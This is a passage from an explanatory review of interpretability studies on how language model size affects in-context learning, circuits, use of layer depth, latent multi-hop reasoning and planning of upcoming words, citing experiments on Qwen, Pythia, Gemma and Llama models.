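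*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports a more controlled test of size, comparing four Qwen3 models without instruction tuning. Each prompt had 12 examples from one of four tasks, such as telling sentences about animals from sentences about food. The researchers ran each prompt once with its normal labels and once with the two labels swapped.

They measured how strongly a model prefers the label that fits the examples. This margin is the logarithm of that label's probability minus the logarithm of the other's. Comparing the two versions of a prompt separates two influences:

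margin with normal labels = R + P

margin with flipped labels = R − P

*R* is the influence of the examples, and *P* is the influence of the words' meaning. The 4-billion-parameter model had margins of 5.40 and 0.35, which give an *R* of about 2.87 and a *P* of about 2.52.

| Parameters | Layers | Pull of the examples (R) | Pull of word meaning (P) | Margin with flipped labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
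| 0.6 billion | 28 | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 28 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.14 |
| 4 billion | 36 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion | 36 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.05 |

The examples and the meanings of the words both had more influence in larger models, but the influence of the examples grew faster. In the smallest model, the two almost exactly cancelled out. In the largest, the label that fits the examples had a margin of 1.05, which makes it nearly three times as likely as the other label. Both influences were present even in the smallest model, so the models differ in the balance between them. Gao and Gao also identified attention heads that carry the influence of the examples and others that weaken the influence of word meaning, and compared both kinds across sizes.

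This may also explain why the ability seemed to emerge suddenly in 2023. Accuracy depends only on which label is more likely. A model gives the usual answer as long as *P* is larger than *R*, even if the pull of the examples has grown, and its answers reverse once *R* is larger. A gradual change in the balance between *P* and *R* can therefore produce a sharp change in accuracy, especially if the balance is similar for most prompts.

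The largest increase in the flipped-label margin is between the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models. Both have the same number of layers, so greater depth can't explain the increase. The larger model's additional parameters must come from greater width of some kind. The two smallest models also have the same depth, but their margins differ too little to support a conclusion.

In this family, instruction tuning changed the balance between the examples and word meaning only a little. Both influences were about 2.5 times as strong in the tuned version of the 4-billion-parameter model, at 7.30 for the examples and 6.75 for word meaning. The flipped-label margin therefore rose slightly, whereas instruction tuning had made PaLM less likely to follow flipped labels.

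The Qwen3 results support the idea that size has a real effect within one family, but the irregular Gemma results show that the effect doesn't appear in every family or with every kind of prompt. The largest models in both 2026 studies have 8 billion parameters, and no flipped-label results seem to have been published for the leading models of late 2026. So it is unclear whether the examples' advantage keeps growing in much larger models or whether those models' later training matters more.

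## Do larger language models use different internal mechanisms?

The larger Qwen3 models follow flipped labels more readily, but that doesn't show whether they process the examples in a new way. Gao and Gao found the same two influences on the answer at every size, in different proportions. Studies of other tasks have mostly found, similarly, that size affects which components take part, and how many, more than it affects the steps of the computation. The main exceptions are tasks that small models can't do.

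### What a circuit is

A language model uses the same weights for thousands of tasks, so researchers usually study only the part responsible for one behaviour, which they call a circuit. A circuit consists of attention heads, MLP blocks and the connections that carry one component's output to another.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) uses the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". In an altered version, Mary gives the drink and the answer is "John". To test a proposed circuit, researchers run the original sentence but replace the values on every connection outside the circuit with those from the altered version. If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. A circuit often contains less than 5 percent of the connections,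 so this test is activation patching on nearly the whole model.

Patching each connection separately would take too long in a large model, so Tigges and colleagues estimated every connection's importance from gradients. They then searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance.

Attention heads in a small model don't correspond one to one with heads in a large model. To compare circuits across sizes, researchers therefore classify heads by what they do and check whether the same kinds of head pass information to each other in the same order.

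### The same steps with different heads

Tigges and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text. They measured behaviour in models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and looked for circuits in those with up to 2.8 billion. Besides the task with names, the models had to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, make a verb agree with its subject, and complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

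The circuit for names works in three steps:

1. Induction heads, usually together with heads that detect repeated tokens, find that "John" has already appeared.
2. Inhibition heads steer later heads away from the repeated name.
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

To check these steps, the researchers altered one group of heads only where the next group uses its output, then compared the effect with that of altering everything the next group depends on. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the expected connections generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and the heads in the last step for more than 70 percent. The circuit in the 160-million-parameter model had no heads for detecting repeated tokens, but otherwise the method was much the same at every size except 70 million parameters, where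 the model never learned the task.

The heads that carried out the steps were less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to act as a name mover after 4 billion training tokens and stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance didn't fall. Circuit size also correlated with model size, with coefficients between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task.

These tasks are all easy enough that every model except the smallest performed about equally well, so extra size could improve little. The 160-million-parameter model has 12 layers, more than enough for a three-step method. As in the experiments on tracking reordered objects, even the small models had enough capacity for the method that the large ones used. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which small models can't solve, might show different trends. They also compared the steps in detail only for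 the names task.

Classifying heads by type can also mislead, because heads of the same type can have opposite effects. In an earlier study of GPT-2, copy-suppression heads hurt performance by lowering the score of the correct name, but in Pythia they help by lowering the score of the wrong name.

### Why counting components can mislead

Circuits with different components, or different numbers of them, can use the same method. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to continue a repeated sequence, as induction heads do, and only the frequency of the tokens in the training text varied.

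The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. Yet connections found with one group of tokens also worked for the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuit's performance. Even repeated searches with the same group of tokens gave different circuits. When several paths through a model can perform the same computation, the path a search finds depends on small chance differences.

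To check their method, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The method found two different mechanisms in these models, so its failure to find different mechanisms in Pythia is some evidence that Pythia doesn't have them, although it could have missed differences between token positions or inside a single component. Researchers can't run the same test across model sizes, because a circuit from one model can't be inserted into a model of a different width. They therefore can't rule out that the larger circuits Tigges and colleagues found in larger models partly reflect redundant paths.

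Models from different families can also differ more than models of different sizes. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) counted how many heads he had to remove to destroy 80 percent of a model's performance on three tasks. The factual recall results in the table are based on facts that all the models in a family could complete.

| Model | Names | Induction | Factual recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
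| Pythia, 160 million | 5 | Could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(The paper's text also gives a count of eight for factual recall in the smallest Qwen model.)

Venkatesh attributes the contrast to grouped-query attention, in which several of Qwen's heads share some of their weights. Disabling one shared set affects six or seven heads at once, so the counts for the two families may not be comparable. The families also differ in training data, and Venkatesh acknowledges that only matched models with and without shared weights could isolate the cause.

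A low count also doesn't mean that one head performs the whole task. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for the names task is in the first layer. A first-layer head can detect a repeated name, but it can't carry out the later steps that depend on this result. Removing it probably destroys information that the rest of the circuit needs.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison of width. It examines sentences where a phrase appears away from the place it belongs, such as "What did the child read?" The Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, whose architectures differ only in width, processed these sentences in much the same way. Models with more layers processed them in earlier layers, but still used one shared mechanism for different kinds of sentence.

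### Results that depend on the family

Some researchers compare features instead of heads. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a model's internal values as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature represents one concept. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that the share of features that respond to just one token was 0.47 percent in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model and 0.14 percent in the 9-billion-parameter one.

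This suggests that a smaller share of the larger model's features are tied to individual tokens. But the share also depends on the autoencoder, since autoencoders with more features have a higher share of token-specific ones. The autoencoders for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had almost none, so the share isn't a reliable measure of model size across model families.

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studies how models represent giving in when a user disputes their answer. It compares the internal directions associated with four kinds of pushback, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. In Llama models, the score for the least similar pair fell from 0.51 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 3 billion and 0.25 at 8 billion. In five Qwen models, it stayed between 0.67 and 0.87. This suggests that larger Llama models separate the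 kinds of pushback more, whereas Qwen models group them closely at every size. The three Llama models derive from the same parent model, so separately trained ones might differ more.

### What deeper models do with their extra layers

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied whole models, rather than circuits for single tasks, to find out whether deeper models use their extra layers for new kinds of computation or spread the same kinds over more layers.

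In one test, they skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. They then looked at the vector that each later layer adds to the running sum, the residual stream, and calculated

effect on a later layer = size of the change in its vector / normal size of its vector

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly affected later layers. The effect was much weaker in the second half, and it almost disappeared for the tokens that followed. The later layers still mattered for predicting the next token, so they seem to make largely separate adjustments to that prediction. When the researchers decoded a prediction after every layer, the top five tokens began to match the final top five around the middle of the model.

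If models solved problems by combining intermediate results, harder problems should rely more on later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with factual questions that required different numbers of steps and maths problems of different difficulty, using 20 examples at each level. They found that harder problems did not rely more on later layers.

Csordás and colleagues directly compared two Qwen 2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers, the other with 14 billion and 48 layers. For each of the 1,344 pairs of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's internal values from the smaller one's. The best matches were at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of the smaller model corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the larger one. If the larger model had used its extra layers for new computations, those layers should have been hard to predict. They conclude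 that the larger model is more like a stretched version of the smaller one.

The evidence for stretching is good for the whole model, but it has the same weakness as probing. A linear map shows that similar information is available at similar relative depths, but this doesn't prove that the two models compute it the same way. A new computation that matters for only a few inputs would also barely change the average error. The skipping experiments did reveal some pairs of layers that depend strongly on each other, as the layers behind induction heads do.

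*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended the comparison to four sizes of Qwen 2.5. By one of the paper's measures, a model's effective depth is the depth at which it switches from mostly erasing information in the running sum to mostly strengthening it. The table gives this depth for instruction-tuned models on school maths problems.

| Parameters | Layers | Effective depth | Share of all layers |
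| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 20 | 75% |
| 7 billion | 28 | 20 | 75% |
| 14 billion | 48 | 32 | 69% |
| 32 billion | 64 | 46 | 73% |

The two smallest models have equal depth and switched at the same layer, although one has nearly five times as many parameters as the other. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning had no greater effective depth than their counterparts, so their better results probably come from writing more steps. Hu and colleagues admit that some of their measures are unstable. By one of these measures, a single 1.5-billion-parameter model had an effective depth of 20 layers on everyday language questions, 1 on school maths and 24 on competition maths.

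Training can change how models use depth. Transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on maths problems used later layers for later steps. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports similar results for GPT-2 and Pythia models trained further on questions about relations. When this training left the models free to change, they used more layers to combine information on harder questions and reached plausible answers earlier on easy ones. The evidence was weaker when the training also had to preserve their general language ability. These results suggest that the architecture alone doesn't explain why ordinary language models use depth in a fixed way.

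### Many layers making similar corrections

Extra layers can improve predictions without doing anything new. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* that most middle layers make similar corrections, each with its own error, and that some of these errors cancel when the corrections are added up. If the errors are independent, the average squared error is inversely proportional to the number of layers.

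Several measurements fit this account. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers changed the internal values by similar small amounts for 99.6 percent of tokens. Across Pythia models, the average change per layer was roughly inversely proportional to depth. Liu and colleagues also fitted a formula to about 200 language models of different shapes:

loss = a / width^0.98 + b / depth^1.2 + c / data^0.30 + constant

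The depth exponent is uncertain by about 0.3 either way, so it could be 1. If it is, doubling the number of layers would halve the part of the loss due to limited depth.

Averaging is a more likely explanation for most layers than the alternative, that the layers follow one smooth path in ever finer steps. A smooth path can also make the loss fall with depth, but it wouldn't produce the nearly unrelated directions in which successive layers changed the values. The loss also behaved differently in small networks trained to follow a smooth path, falling roughly as 1/depth³ after long training. However, the averaging explanation describes average loss over ordinary text, and a task that needs several steps in order may be too rare to affect that average.

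### Two-step questions without written reasoning

To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model first has to identify the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then recall his mother. Researchers call Wonder the bridge entity, and call the reasoning latent if the model doesn't write it down.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested the two steps separately in LLaMA-2 models, using 45,595 questions of 52 types. For the first step, they decoded the internal values at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and measured the probability of the first token of Wonder's name. They counted how often this probability was higher than when the prompt named a different song, such as "Thriller".

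For the second step, they shifted the internal values slightly in the direction that makes Wonder's name more likely, then checked whether the model's answer moved closer to its answer to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Chance is 50 percent in both tests. The table gives the result at the best layer and the number of question types for which it exceeded 80 percent.

| Parameters | First step | Second step | Types with a strong first step | Types with a strong second step |
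| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 71% | 64% | 18 | 10 |
| 13 billion | 72% | 65% | 25 | 7 |
| 70 billion | 78% | 61% | 34 | 5 |

Only the first step improved with size. But the second test measures only the direction in which the answer moves, so a larger model could use the bridge entity more strongly without scoring higher. Yang and colleagues also examined one layer at a time, which could miss reasoning spread over several layers.

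The order of the layers probably makes the second step difficult. A model runs each layer only once, so it has to identify the bridge entity before it reaches the layers that store the second fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes earlier studies which found that models often retrieve the right bridge entity but don't use it in higher layers.

*ImplicitHop* (2026) tests combining facts separately from recalling them. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered with their written reasoning turned off. When the facts were in the prompt, they got at least 94 percent of questions with up to three steps right. When they had to recall the facts, they got only 37 to 64 percent of two-step questions right, even though they could recall each fact alone. In a separate test on artificial graphs, the three models could nearly always name a neighbour of a given point, but named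 a point two steps away only 9 to 40 percent of the time. Twelve other models, from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern, so increasing size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem.

Combining facts from the prompt seems to require a fairly large model or a lot of training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes transformers with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Given three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, the models chose the right year about half the time, compared with a third by chance. Most of that advantage over chance disappeared when 500 tokens of other text came first.

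A model can also answer a natural question correctly from memory, if its training text stated the combined fact. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) rules this out by training GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

Later models did better on real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* uses questions such as "Which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died?" Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of two-step and 34 percent of three-step questions correctly, compared with 31 and 7 percent for Claude Opus 4. The newer Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4. The developers haven't published the sizes of these models, so it's unclear whether size explains the improvement.

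### Choosing a word in advance

Larger models also develop the ability to prepare for a word before writing it. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", a model must already represent "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested this in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). The two smallest models always chose "a". Accuracy on sentences that needed "an" rose through the middle sizes and passed 80 percent only at 14 billion parameters.

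The researchers traced the cause with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reproduce what an MLP block computes. Features for "accountant" were active before the article and made "an" more likely. Removing them lowered the probability of "an", and making them five times as strong raised it, even in 4- and 8-billion-parameter models that had predicted "a". When these middle-sized models failed, far fewer of the features were active than when they succeeded. In the 14-billion-parameter model, many were active in both cases. Much of the change with size therefore seems to come from larger models using the same mechanism more reliably, rather than replacing it.

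Rhyming couplets require planning further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen altered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, which made the 14-billion-parameter model switch to a new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme generally didn't suit it any better than the original words did, so they found little evidence that the model had built the line around it.

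Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied couplets written by Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. They trained probes to predict the rhyme word of the second line from the model's internal values at the line break, before that line began. For example, if the first line ended in "fright" and the model later wrote "night", the probe had to predict "night". The advantage of these probes over ones trained one token later grew with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

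Patching gave a different result. Replacing the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in up to 63 percent of samples from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. It had almost no effect in any of the other models, including Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters and Llama with 70 billion, which continued to take the rhyme from the last word of the first line. Around layer 30 of the large Gemma model, the source of the rhyme shifted from that word to the line break, and five attention heads accounted for most of the transfer.

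This is one of the clearest cases of a larger model using a different internal mechanism from smaller models in its family. But it is only one model, and Ma and Rui used only five pairs of couplets for the patching at each layer. Larger models from the other two families didn't use this mechanism, so size alone can't explain it.
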